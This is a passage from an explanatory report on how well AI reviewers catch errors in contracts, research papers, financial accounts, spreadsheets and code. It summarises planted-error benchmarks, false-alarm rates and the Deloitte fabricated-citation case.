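Qualified people can disagree about the correct answers used to grade an AI's legal work. In *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026), two annotators trained in French law decided whether passages from court decisions implicitly applied a particular article of the law. They agreed in 66.6% of cases, so an AI that matched one annotator perfectly would have disagreed with the other a third of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was only 0.33.

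Many tests don't show how much legal experts disagree. *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025) points out that studies of legal text often use a single annotator or do not report how far the annotators agreed. CLAUSE reports almost perfect agreement (a kappa of 0.98) among the three people who checked its planted flaws, but they were language-technology researchers. The one legal expert only confirmed that the categories of flaws were realistic.

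*ACORD* (2025), a collection of clauses for contract drafting, used a more careful rating process. Two experienced attorneys and a student rated each clause separately, and a panel of three to six lawyers settled their disagreements. Each clause therefore has a single rating, though a different panel might sometimes have chosen another.

As with the liability cap, whether a clause is a defect depends on the client. CLAUSE gives its flaw-writing model an example that changes a supplier's duty from "shall deliver" to "shall make every effort" to deliver. The buyer's lawyer would object to this change, but the supplier's lawyer might have asked for it. The Japanese checklists avoid this ambiguity by always taking the startup's side, so an excellent review written for the other party would score badly.

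LegalOn's benchmark shows how easily the two sides of a contract get mixed up. One of its lease guidelines protects the tenant by requiring that the tenant be free to transfer the lease without consent. But LegalOn describes the danger of a wrong answer as "your tenant" gaining that right, which is a landlord's concern.

Before anyone prepares the answer key, a buyer testing an AI reviewer on its own contracts should therefore write down which party it is and which terms it will accept or refuse. Two lawyers can then mark the same contracts separately. The issues they both raise are a fair test of recall. If only one lawyer raises an issue, the business needs to decide whether it counts before the AI is marked down for missing it.

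## How well AI review finds errors in research papers and analytical reports

A market analysis has no test suite and usually no playbook to check it against. To review a report on cold-storage warehouses, an AI has to redo the arithmetic, confirming for example that a $4 billion market growing at 6% a year reaches about $7.2 billion in ten years. It also has to check whether the recommendation follows from the evidence and whether the cited sources support the text. Finally, it has to notice what is missing, such as an explanation of which warehouses were counted.

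Most tests of how well AI review finds errors in analysis use scientific papers, which are easy to obtain and alter, and which combine numbers, arguments and citations much as analytical reports do. Consultants often explain their methods in less detail than scientists do, so the results may not apply exactly to their reports.

### One hundred errors in psychology papers

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted ten errors in each of ten open-access psychology papers. The errors came from a list of 62 types, including statistical mistakes, poor measurements and unjustified causal claims. Some changed the text and others deleted part of it. General-purpose models and two paid tools for reviewing papers, Refine.ink and Reviewer3, reviewed the papers. A language model then judged whether their comments matched the planted errors.

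| Reviewer | Errors caught (of 100) | Comments made | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | $0.30 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 | $0.30 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 60 | 421 | $0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 | $0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59 | 310 | $0.25 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 | about $50 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 56 | 278 | $0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, thinking | 52 | 227 | $0.40 |
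| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 | $0.03 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36 | 200 | under $0.01 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 | subscription |

With only 100 errors, a score of 71 has a 95% interval of 61% to 79%, so the order in the middle of the table is unreliable. The scores also depend on the test's difficulty, which Litvak increased by writing subtler errors after the models easily found the first set. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test on 74 papers from eight fields, in which the best set-up found 71.6% of the planted errors. The top scores in the two tests are almost the same, but that may be a coincidence, since each team chose its own errors.

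Litvak did not measure false alarms, and the systems that caught the most errors generally also made the most comments. In its best run, GPT-5.5 made 512 comments, about 51 per paper. If each catch took one comment, about 440 of them matched no planted error. Nobody checked how many of those were right, and some may have been, because the original papers had flaws of their own. GPT-5.5's precision could therefore be as low as 14% or far higher.

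Running the same model three times found no additional errors, although repeated runs did help in the code reviews and security scans described earlier. Combining different systems worked much better. The general-purpose models together caught 91 errors, and adding the two paid tools raised the total to 93 (a later section covers pooling reviewers). Of all the systems, Refine.ink caught the most errors that the best single model had missed, but it cost more than 150 times as much per paper as GPT-5.5.

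Litvak spot-checked the planted errors and the judge's decisions but did not verify them all by hand, so a few of the planted errors may be invalid. This matters most for the handful that every system missed.

### Missing information

All seven errors that no AI system caught were omissions. In one paper, Litvak deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, manipulations and exclusions, along with the details of their preregistration, a public plan filed before a study begins. Without this information, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and published only the one that worked, so a careful reviewer would ask about it.

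Omissions are the hardest defects to find in this test because, as with missing features in code, the remaining text may contain no errors. Litvak also cites AbsenceBench, an earlier test in which models did badly at identifying deleted passages even when given both the original and the shortened document.

With a list of required terms, a contract reviewer can find omissions by checking for each term. A buyer can check an analysis the same way by asking which warehouses the consultants counted, which years they excluded, where the growth rate came from, and what other forecasts they considered. Litvak did not compare different instructions, so the test does not show how many of the seven omissions a list of such questions would have caught.

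### Running code and opening sources

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, tested whether tools help. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints (papers posted online before formal review), half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. Each paper had one unaltered copy and three altered ones. Nearly every altered copy contained one numerical error, one mathematical error, one misrepresented source and one general problem, such as an abstract that contradicts the body. The errors ranged from subtle to blatant.

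The twelve reviewers included Skepthical, which the researchers built. It recomputes numbers with code, checks equations with algebra software, and downloads cited papers to compare them with the text. Claude Code, a general-purpose agent, had similar tools but could decide whether to use them. The table covers some of the reviewers and shows the share of errors each one caught. The "short" prompt was one sentence asking for a referee's report, while the "detailed" prompt had almost 6,000 words of instructions.

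| Reviewer | Numbers, astrophysics | Mathematics, astrophysics | Citations, astrophysics | All errors, astrophysics | All errors, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short prompt | 13% | 2% | 4% | 12% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, short prompt | 56% | 33% | 9% | 37% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed prompt | 79% | 55% | 21% | 53% | 72% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7, short prompt | 42% | 19% | 9% | 29% | 34% |
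| Claude Code with Opus 4.7, detailed prompt | 91% | 71% | 27% | 61% | 73% |
| GPT-5.5, short prompt | 80% | 74% | 22% | 60% | 64% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed prompt | 80% | 76% | 18% | 61% | 81% |
| Skepthical | 80% | 74% | 47% | 71% | 77% |

Running code helped when there was something to compute. With the detailed prompt, Claude Code caught 12 percentage points more of the numerical errors in astrophysics papers than the same model without tools, and 16 points more of the mathematical errors. Tools made no significant difference on the machine-learning papers, which had fewer equations. With the short prompt, Claude Code read the paper and replied without writing any code, and it did worse than the model alone.

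Opening the cited sources helped most with citation errors in astrophysics, where Skepthical caught 47% and no other reviewer in the main comparison caught more than 27%. Claude Code could also have downloaded the cited papers, but never did. Skepthical's lead disappeared in machine learning, because the models had better recall of that literature and could reject more of the false claims without opening the sources. A warehouse report that cites obscure trade statistics is probably more like the astrophysics papers.

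Even Skepthical checks only a sample of citations, at most ten important claims and three suspicious ones per paper. Most of the citation errors it missed were in claims it had never selected. Its algebra checks contributed little, since its mathematics report identified only 7 of the 31 mathematical errors it caught in astrophysics. Models reading the whole paper found most of the others.

GPT-5.5, given a 471-word prompt that listed the four kinds of error, nearly matched Skepthical at a much lower cost. It caught 69% of the errors in astrophysics papers and 76% in machine learning papers, rates statistically indistinguishable from Skepthical's. However, 17% of its comments on the unaltered astrophysics papers were clearly false, compared with 3% of Skepthical's.

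Those percentages are shares of comments judged false, so they are closer to one minus precision than to a false-alarm rate, which would be measured on clean papers. The overall rates were below 10% for most reviewers, but mathematical comments were much less reliable, with 30% judged false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. Skepthical's own mathematics module judged the mathematical comments, which may bias those results in Skepthical's favor. The models that judged general comments often disagreed with one another, so the low overall rates are tentative.

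### High scores for flawed papers

An AI reviewer may give a paper a high score without checking it closely. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) had two older open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, review 165 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Human reviewers had given clearly rejected papers an average score of 3.4 and clearly accepted ones 6.8. When the models read only the text, their average scores for each group were between 7.0 and 7.2.

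Alharbi also planted 145 errors in 55 of the papers and left in the evidence that contradicted each one. The models found 12.1% of the errors. Telling them to cross-check numbers, figures and references raised that to 22.2%. Supplying the figures lowered detection and raised scores. Half of the reviews written without figures described figures the models had never received.

A model acting as editor then read each pair of reviews and accepted or rejected the paper. Its decisions matched the conference's 60.6% of the time, the same rate as a rule that accepted every paper with an average AI score of at least 6.

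Newer models such as GPT-5.5 find far more errors, so 12.1% is a poor guide to what a buyer would get today. The scores are still a reason to ask an AI reviewer for specific checks and evidence instead of a mark out of ten.

### Errors that led to corrections and retractions

Planted errors may differ from those researchers make. SPOT, a benchmark introduced in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025), uses real errors that authors acknowledged or that led to retractions. The best model in the original test found 21.1% of them. SPOT's answer key may be incomplete, because a paper can contain smaller errors that the author's note does not mention.

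In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 29 errors selected from SPOT, all in equations and proofs from 26 mathematics and computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of the errors (55.2%) in a single pass. Google's Paper Assistant Tool, which runs on the same model, found 26 (89.7%).

The tool divides a paper into sections and uses more computing time on the difficult ones. Separate agents examine each section with access to the full paper, and another agent combines their reports and uses web search to catch invented papers or theorems. In one case, Gemini on its own accepted a false mathematical claim, but the tool constructed a counterexample that invalidated the paper's main theorem.

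Better models explain only part of the rise from 21.1% to 55.2%. Google's grader was more lenient than the original, accepting any logically equivalent description of an error, and Google left out the figure errors that make up much of SPOT. The comparison between 55.2% and 89.7% is fairer because the papers and the grader were the same. But with 29 errors, the 95% intervals are wide: 38% to 72% for Gemini alone and 74% to 96% for the tool. Google tested its own product and did not report how often the tool raised false alarms on these papers.

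Surveys of authors give some idea of how common false alarms are. Google offered earlier versions of the tool to authors at two computer science conferences, STOC and ICML. More than 90% of respondents found the feedback mostly or very helpful, but only 56% at STOC and 65% at ICML considered it mostly or entirely factual. At ICML, 35% said the tool had found a significant theoretical error that took over an hour to fix. Many authors evidently thought finding real errors was worth the time they spent on false alarms.

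### References that do not exist

Language models sometimes invent references, and human reviewers often don't notice. An audit by the AI-detection company GPTZero found fabricated citations in 53 of the 4,841 papers that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted in 2025. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested how well AI catches fabricated citations, using 2,526 references, some correct and others with faults such as an invented title or the wrong authors.

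| Checker | Faulty references flagged | Correct references flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 16% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 41% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 97% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 70% |
| bibtex-updater, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 4% |

In a report with 200 references, four of them faulty, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would flag nearly all of the faulty ones but also about 32 correct ones.

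Database searches helped GPT-5.1 find more faulty references but did not reduce its false alarms. Every database has gaps, and the model tended to flag a reference as soon as one search found no match. The last set-up in the table avoids this by having a rule-based program, bibtex-updater, settle the clear cases and a model judge only the uncertain ones. Kim and colleagues developed the program alongside the test, so they treat its results as an upper limit.

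GPT-5.1 made more errors on recent sources, wrongly flagging 76% of genuine papers from 2024 and 2025, many of which were too new to be in its training data. A market analysis is likely to rely on recent sources, so a buyer should look up a flagged reference before accusing anyone of inventing it. HALLMARK also tests only whether a reference's details are correct, not whether the source supports the sentence that cites it.

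### Deloitte's report to the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, a system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. Deloitte's report cost A$440,000, according to the Associated Press' *Deloitte to partially refund Australian govt for AI errors in report* (2025), and the department published it in July 2025.

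The report cited two books attributed to the law professor Lisa Burton Crawford and an article attributed to Carolyn Adams, none of which exist. It also gave the wrong title for an article by Terry Carney and included a made-up quotation from a court judgment. Chris Rudge, a Sydney University researcher in health and welfare law, noticed the problem when he saw one of the books, which he had never heard of and thought sounded preposterous (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*). He alerted the media, and the department learned of the errors from a journalist.

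In a letter released by the Department of Finance, Deloitte explained that its staff had used generative AI to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format citations. They had reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. Deloitte (2025) later apologized and accepted that it had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes.

The department demanded that Deloitte return the final instalment of A$97,587.11. By early October, Deloitte had refunded that amount, about 22% of the price, according to Senate testimony described in the Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025).

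This was a failure to check AI-assisted work. The published letters do not suggest that anyone had an AI system review the finished report, so the case provides no evidence of how often AI review catches errors. A search for the cited books would probably have exposed them, and a comparison with the judgment would have exposed the quotation. Deloitte maintained that the errors did not affect its findings or recommendations, a claim that a reference check could not have settled.

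Similar cases have kept appearing. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes fake studies in a healthcare report for a Canadian province. *A report on the benefits of AI was reportedly full of AI hallucinations* (Moon, 2026) covers a KPMG paper, and TechRadar's *PwC left red-faced after being caught using AI hallucinations and fake citations* covers several PwC reports.

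## How well AI review finds errors in financial statements and spreadsheets

Company accounts are easier to check by rule than research papers or consultants' reports, because many of the figures have to agree with one another. Line items must add up to their totals. On the balance sheet, assets must equal liabilities plus equity (the owners' share). Net income on the income statement must match the first figure on the cash flow statement, and the closing cash on the cash flow statement must match the cash on the balance sheet. A short program can test all of these rules, but accounts that pass every test can still be wrong.

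Suppose the buyer is considering acquiring a cold-storage company. The company starts the year with $2 million in cash, $10 million of new refrigeration equipment and $5 million of debt. During the year, it takes in $6 million and pays $4 million in running costs. The equipment should last ten years, so the company should record $1 million a year of depreciation, the expense that spreads the equipment's cost over its life. The table shows the correct accounts and two faulty versions, in millions of dollars and ignoring tax.

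| | Correct | Wrong on the balance sheet only | Wrong throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depreciation on the income statement | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Net income | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Cash at year end | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Equipment at year end | 9.0 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Total assets | 13.0 | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| Debt | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Equity | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.5 |

In the middle version, someone deducted only $0.5 million from the value of the equipment on the balance sheet. Assets now exceed debt plus equity by $0.5 million, and any program that compares the two totals will detect the difference. In the last version, the company assumed that the equipment would last 20 years. Everything balances, but profit is 50% too high. To find that error, a reviewer needs evidence from outside the accounts, such as the manufacturer's estimate of how long the equipment lasts.

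### Planted errors in company accounts

The *FINVERBENCH* test (Panda, May 2026) planted errors in the annual accounts of 43 large US companies. Each altered copy had one wrong figure, which was off by one of six amounts ranging from 0.5% to 20% of the true value. Panda left out mismatched depreciation figures because companies report depreciation too inconsistently in the source data.

A conventional program that checked 15 relationships found 53% of the 1,942 planted errors and raised no false alarms, partly because Panda had chosen relationships that hold exactly in the clean accounts. It caught every mismatch between statements but only 31% of the errors in sums within a statement and 14% of those in comparisons with the previous year. With 30 relationships, the program caught every planted error but also flagged every clean set of accounts, because the source data omitted many line items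 and the remaining items often fell short of their totals.

Panda then ran 14 AI models on a smaller sample of 62 faulty sets of accounts and 43 clean ones. The prompt listed common relationships to check. The table shows some of the results.

| Reviewer | Faulty accounts flagged | Clean accounts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Program with 15 rules | 52% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50% | 21% |
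| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 51% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 94% | 74% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 95% |
| GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and five others | 100% | 100% |

The seven models in the last row flagged everything. Panda found that the arithmetic in GPT-4.1's false alarms was nearly always right. For example, the model correctly added up Cisco's cash, receivables and inventory to get $18.2 billion, then reported an error because total current assets were $35.0 billion. The difference came from items such as prepaid expenses, which the simplified accounts did not list, so a calculator would only have confirmed the mismatch. The prompt may have contributed to the false alarms, since its checklist used simplified sums. Panda wrote another version with a warning about missing lines but left testing it for later work.

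Claude Sonnet 4's perfect score was partly due to a clue in the planted errors. The accounts otherwise used whole millions, but an error could turn $532 million into $534.66 million, and the model sometimes pointed to the odd decimals. When Panda rounded the planted figures, the model's recall fell to 79%, still with no false alarms, though with only 43 clean sets the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 8%. The later Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged every clean set, so a good result for one version is weak evidence of how the next will perform.

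Before rounding, the size of an error had little effect on whether the models caught it. Claude Sonnet 4 caught errors of every size, and Qwen 3 did slightly better on errors under 1% than on those over 5%. The 15-rule program also caught small errors about as often as large ones when it reported any difference above 0.01%, because detection depended on whether it checked the relationship involved. Allowing differences of up to 1% cut its recall to 39%, and a 5% allowance cut it to 22%. Some tolerance is necessary for rounding, but the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) warns that a percentage alone cannot settle whether an error matters.

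### When there is more than one defect

Panda planted one error at a time, while real accounts may contain several. Xue's *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (September 2026) tested what happens when a second defect appears beside the first. It used logs of simulated trading and tool use by AI agents rather than accounts, but explicit rules determine whether each log entry is valid.

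Each of 100 cases had three versions, with zero, one and two defects. One case was a trading log in which no single asset could exceed 35% of the portfolio. The one-defect version showed an approved holding of 56%. In the two-defect version, the approved holding also differed from the one the agent had requested, with no record of the change. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5 reviewed every version and were told that a log might contain no defects, one or several.

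Adding the second defect made the models less likely to report the first in five of the six combinations of model and data source. The median drop was 27 percentage points, though only three of the drops were statistically significant. In the worst case, GLM-5's recall on tool-use logs fell from 100% to 48%. In the code reviews described earlier, recall was also lower on changes that had many problems.

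DeepSeek-V4-Pro reported defects in 98 of the 100 logs that had none, and GLM-5 did so in 45. DeepSeek-V4-Pro identified both defects in 78 of the logs with two defects, but it added unsupported or duplicate findings in 57 of those, so only 21 of its answers were exactly right. GLM-5 identified both in 23 logs and was exactly right in seven.

In an earlier set of logs, naming the relevant rule in the prompt raised recall for one of the two defects from about 30% to 83% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 93% for GLM-5. Xue did not report false alarms for that experiment, and Panda's results suggest they could be a serious problem with a checklist.

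### Prospectuses, tenders and research reports

Many financial documents mix figures with pages of text, which makes them harder to check with fixed rules. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 973 Chinese documents of this kind, containing 4,123 planted errors. The set excluded balance sheets and income statements. An error counted as caught only if the model quoted the faulty passage and named the right type of error. GPT-4o did best in the main test, from May 2025, and the table shows its results for most of the 15 error types.

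| Type of error | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible date, such as February 30 | 91% | 43% |
| Wrong unit | 90% | 74% |
| Contradictory dates | 80% | 39% |
| Missing number | 74% | 55% |
| Statements that contradict each other | 68% | 32% |
| Misused financial term | 67% | 60% |
| Different figures for the same thing | 60% | 9% |
| Omitted financial information, such as a growth rate | 49% | 19% |
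| Conflicting clauses | 43% | 57% |
| Wrong law cited | 27% | 60% |
| Wrong calculation | 22% | 6% |
| Ambiguous wording | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4o missed most of the calculation errors, and only about one in 16 of the such errors it reported was real. Its scores may be inflated because GPT-4o also wrote the planted errors. Two finance students who checked 100 of the documents found 44% to 61% of the errors in each of three broad categories, and 83% to 85% of the errors they reported were real. GPT-4o found 52% to 79%, but only 28% to 43% of the errors it reported were real.

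A newer model, GPT-5, found half of the 198 errors in a small English set, with 57% precision. In the Chinese test, models did much worse on long documents. The best F1 score was about 60% on industry research reports and 10% on bond prospectuses.

### Deliberate misstatements

The cold-storage company could choose the 20-year equipment life deliberately to inflate its profit, and its accounts would still balance. *AuditFraudBench* (Liu, He and colleagues, June 2026) contains 295 examples from SEC enforcement cases against 84 companies. In 107 of the examples, the main misconduct was manipulating an accounting estimate, a category that includes estimates used for depreciation.

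One test gave models 294 misleading passages from the companies' filings and asked them to decide whether each was misleading. GPT-5.5 flagged 4.1%, and the best model, a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen with reasoning turned on, flagged 24.5%. The test included no honest passages, so it can't show whether Qwen was better at recognizing misleading passages or just more likely to flag any passage.

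The low scores are partly due to the test itself. In one passage, the newspaper publisher Tribune attributed a 2% rise in revenue to several parts of its business. Its newspapers were inflating their circulation figures at the time, but nothing in the passage indicated this. DeepSeek-V4-flash called the passage a straightforward description. A human auditor given the same passage would probably have agreed, and would have needed the circulation records to find the problem.

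Some correct answers also had little to do with the fraud. GPT-5.5 flagged a passage from Premier Financial Bancorp because it listed $332 million in loans but only $62 million in total assets. The real misconduct involved fictitious loans and hidden losses, so the model might have missed the fraud if the figures had been consistent.

GPT-5.5 did not always find the cause of an error, even when given more evidence. When Liu and colleagues supplied both the original and the corrected figures, it rejected management's explanation in all 34 cases, but none of the explanations in the test were sound. In one case, MQ Associates had reported a $3.7 million loss as a $1.2 million profit by setting aside too little for bills that would not be paid in full. GPT-5.5 noticed that management's explanation covered the wrong years, but it did not identify the underestimated allowance.

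### Human and AI reviewers of spreadsheets

Spreadsheets need review because small error rates add up along a chain of calculations. If each formula has a 1% chance of being wrong, a result that depends on 100 formulas has a 63% chance of relying on at least one error. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reports that intensive inspections found errors in 94% of 85 working spreadsheets.

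People often miss these errors. Across nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants, the average detection rate was 60%. Some errors are much harder to find than others. In one study of experienced spreadsheet developers, fewer than 10% of participants caught each of the three hardest errors, and fewer than 60% caught even the easiest. Another study found that experience made people faster but no better at finding errors.

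According to *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008), detection rates approach 90% only for typing mistakes and references to the wrong cell in short formulas, and are far lower for faulty logic, long formulas and omissions. In an experiment described in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007), individuals caught 63% of the errors and teams of three caught 83%.

*MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026) used an LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to grade spreadsheets, and tested the judge by planting errors in seven correct financial workbooks. The judge caught 20 of the 22 errors in how formulas were written, including ranges that left out rows and numbers typed in place of formulas.

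The AI review missed both errors involving absolute references, which keep a formula pointing at the same cell when someone copies the formula. Suppose cell B1 holds an exchange rate and a formula multiplies the first price in a list by B1. If the reference to B1 isn't absolute, copying the formula down a row makes Excel multiply the next price by B2, which may contain something else. A buyer can catch this by changing the exchange rate and checking whether every converted price changes.

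Gemini's 91% is not comparable with Panko's 60%, because the judge had a correct solution to compare with each workbook. A buyer usually has no such solution. The sample of 22 errors is also too small for a precise estimate. The judge did report faulty logic that a check of the final number would have missed. In one workbook built by an AI agent, a formula added up the wrong four quarters but happened to give the right answer.

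### Checks that ordinary software does better

Ordinary software is the better choice for any check that someone can write as an exact rule. It can add up every column, compare a figure across statements, reject February 30, find a typed number in a row of formulas and recalculate a workbook after a change to an input. It gives the same answer every time, and a long document does not make it less accurate.

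Language models are more useful for working out which figures should be related. When He et al. vetted the calculation errors they had planted, they had GPT-4o write out the formulas behind the text rather than judge the numbers directly. In their example, a company cancels 5.76 million shares, or 0.41% of its 1.411 billion. The model turns that sentence into the equation 1.411 × 0.41% = 5.76/1000, which a program can then check.

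The cold-storage company's full ledger would also make the rules more useful. Many of the checks that went wrong in Panda's test did so because the accounts left out line items that a ledger would include.

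## How missing context and divided documents hide defects

The line items missing from Panda's accounts caused false alarms, but missing information can also make a reviewer overlook real defects. Some defects show up only when a passage is compared with another passage or with a fact outside the work. Suppose one clause of the supply contract sends all disputes to arbitration and another, thirty pages later, gives a court sole authority over disputes about termination. Each clause is fine by itself, so a reviewer that has only one of them cannot find the conflict, however capable it is.

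A reviewer often can't tell whether code is safe without seeing the rest of the program. A function, a named block of code that other parts of a program call, may use a memory address without checking that it is valid. That is a security flaw unless every caller checks first. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024) examined 151 functions with known security flaws and found none that a reader could judge vulnerable from the function alone. Of 90 functions labelled secure, 82 would be vulnerable in some plausible surrounding program.

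For *AACR-Bench*, experienced engineers recorded how much of a project a reviewer must see to make each of 1,505 valid comments. The changed lines were enough for 50%. Another 34% required the rest of the file, and 15% required other files or the description of the change. AI models had proposed about three-quarters of the comments, so the share of all defects that depend on distant code may well be higher.

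### One reviewer with the whole document, or five with a part each

Many AI systems split a long document among several copies of a model and combine their reviews into one report. *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (Fukui, 2026) tested how this affects the detection of contradictions between distant sections. Fukui planted four contradictions in each test document: a fund prospectus, a software license and joint development agreement, and technical specifications for a clinical platform and a cloud service. In the license agreement, one clause sent all disputes to arbitration in Singapore, while another gave the Tokyo District Court exclusive jurisdiction over termination.

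In one set-up, a single model reviewed the whole document. In the other, five copies of the same model each saw and reviewed only their own sections, without knowing that the other copies existed or that the document was divided. The system then merged their reviews. Each set-up reviewed each document ten times, which gave every model 160 chances to report a contradiction. An LLM judge with the answer key decided whether the final report had identified each contradiction.

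Fukui also ran the divided set-up on versions without the contradictions. The last column shows how often the report still listed a contradiction, with four checks per report.

| Model | Found with the whole document | Found with the document divided | False alarms when divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.4% | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.2% | 5.6% | 4.2% |
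| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.5% | 13.8% | 6.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, extended reasoning | 76.9% | 26.2% | 9.4% |
| GPT-5 | 71.9% | 1.2% | 3.1% |
| Grok-4 | 78.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.4% | 1.9% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.4% | 0% | 0% |

Llama found almost nothing even with the whole document. Every other model lost about two-thirds or more of its detection rate without it. Extended reasoning helped Opus 4.7, but it also raised false alarms. The 9.4% in the table comes from false alarms in 6 of the 24 clean reports, or a quarter of them.

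Before submitting the paper, Fukui found that the instructions to the five copies named sections of a generic technical specification instead of those in the actual documents. The copies might have missed the contradictions because these instructions made little sense. Fukui corrected the labels for the prospectus and the clinical specification, made sure that different copies received the two sides of each contradiction, and reran the test with Opus 4.7 without extended reasoning. Detection fell from 87.5% (70 of 80) with the whole document to 15.0% (12 of 80) with the divided one. The drop was about as steep as before, so the labels were not the main cause.

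The corrected run covered only one model and eight contradictions, and it excluded the license agreement. One author carried out the whole study using four documents, and the judge saw no more than 8,000 characters of each report, so it may have missed findings near the end. The test conditions are also harsher than those in some real products. Cloudflare's coordinator, for example, can read the source code when it is unsure about a finding. Fukui's figures apply to systems in which nothing compares the parts with one another, and a buyer often can't tell from the finished report whether a product works that way.

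### When more context does not help

Evidence from code suggests that giving a reviewer everything helps less than one might expect. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) tested eight models on 100 pull requests, using issues that human reviewers had raised as the answer key. Given only the changed lines and a short summary, the models found 21% to 31% of the issues.

Kumar then added surrounding code in a second set-up, and both surrounding code and outlines of the tests in a third. All eight models scored lower in both set-ups than they had without the additions. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 0.190 to 0.135 in the second set-up and 0.122 in the third. Its score fell most, from 0.22 to 0.10, on issues that depend on unchanged code in the same file, even though surrounding code ought to help with those.

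Kumar concludes that reviewers should get only the changed lines, but the test doesn't support such broad advice. Even the fullest set-up came to about 2,500 tokens (the word fragments that models read), or a few pages. It showed at most four changed files, while the median pull request changed six. Adding 400 to 800 tokens of surrounding code raised the total by only 200, so the added code may have pushed out part of the change. The score combines recall with precision and penalties for invented problems, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean that a model found fewer issues.

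In *AACR-Bench*, the effect of adding three passages from elsewhere in the project depended on how a program chose them. When the program chose passages with a similar meaning, recall barely changed, at about 47% for GPT-5.2 and 43% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When it matched words instead, recall fell to 44% for GPT-5.2 and 36% for Sonnet, but rose from 27% to 46% for Qwen3 Coder. When Sonnet could search the project itself, its precision rose from 9% to 40%, but its recall fell to 10% because it made far fewer comments.

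The choice of context seems to matter more than the amount. In *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation*, Sun, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-V3, an older model, on 1,438 changes to Go code. A review succeeded if one of its comments led a separate model to make exactly the same fix as the human developer. Even human reviewers' comments met this standard only 36% of the time.

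| What the model received besides the change | Reviews that led to the human fix |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.8% |
| Random code from files in the same change | 23.0% |
| The surrounding function and similar code from files in the same change | 25.6% |
| The same, plus definitions and uses of the names in the change | 24.9% |
| Merged findings from the first and third rows | 28.0% |

The slight drop in the fourth row may be chance, and with a simpler prompt the fullest context did best. But one example shows how extra material can do harm. Code for encrypted traffic passed the label "http" where it should have passed "tls". The model reported the mismatch when it was shown similar code, but no longer did after Sun and colleagues added the definitions and uses. Merging the two reviews recovered findings that either one had missed, but produced about seven comments instead of four.

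### Why both results can be true

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, offer a way to reconcile these findings. They express the quality of divided work, as a fraction of the ideal, as a product:

share kept after splitting × share kept after merging × share kept after the workers' own mistakes

Splitting a document loses the links between its parts, but a single reader makes more mistakes as the text gets longer. Splitting therefore helps only when it prevents more errors than it causes. In tests with 2024 models, dividing a long list of numbers helped the models find a particular value, such as the second-smallest. Dividing a long script made them worse at working out which character was speaking, because the clues were scattered through the text.

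Fukui's contradictions are an extreme case of scattered clues, but the whole document always contained both conflicting passages. The extra code in SWE-PRBench gave the models more to read but may often have lacked the information needed to expose the defect. Context helps when it contains that information and the reviewer compares it with the work under review.

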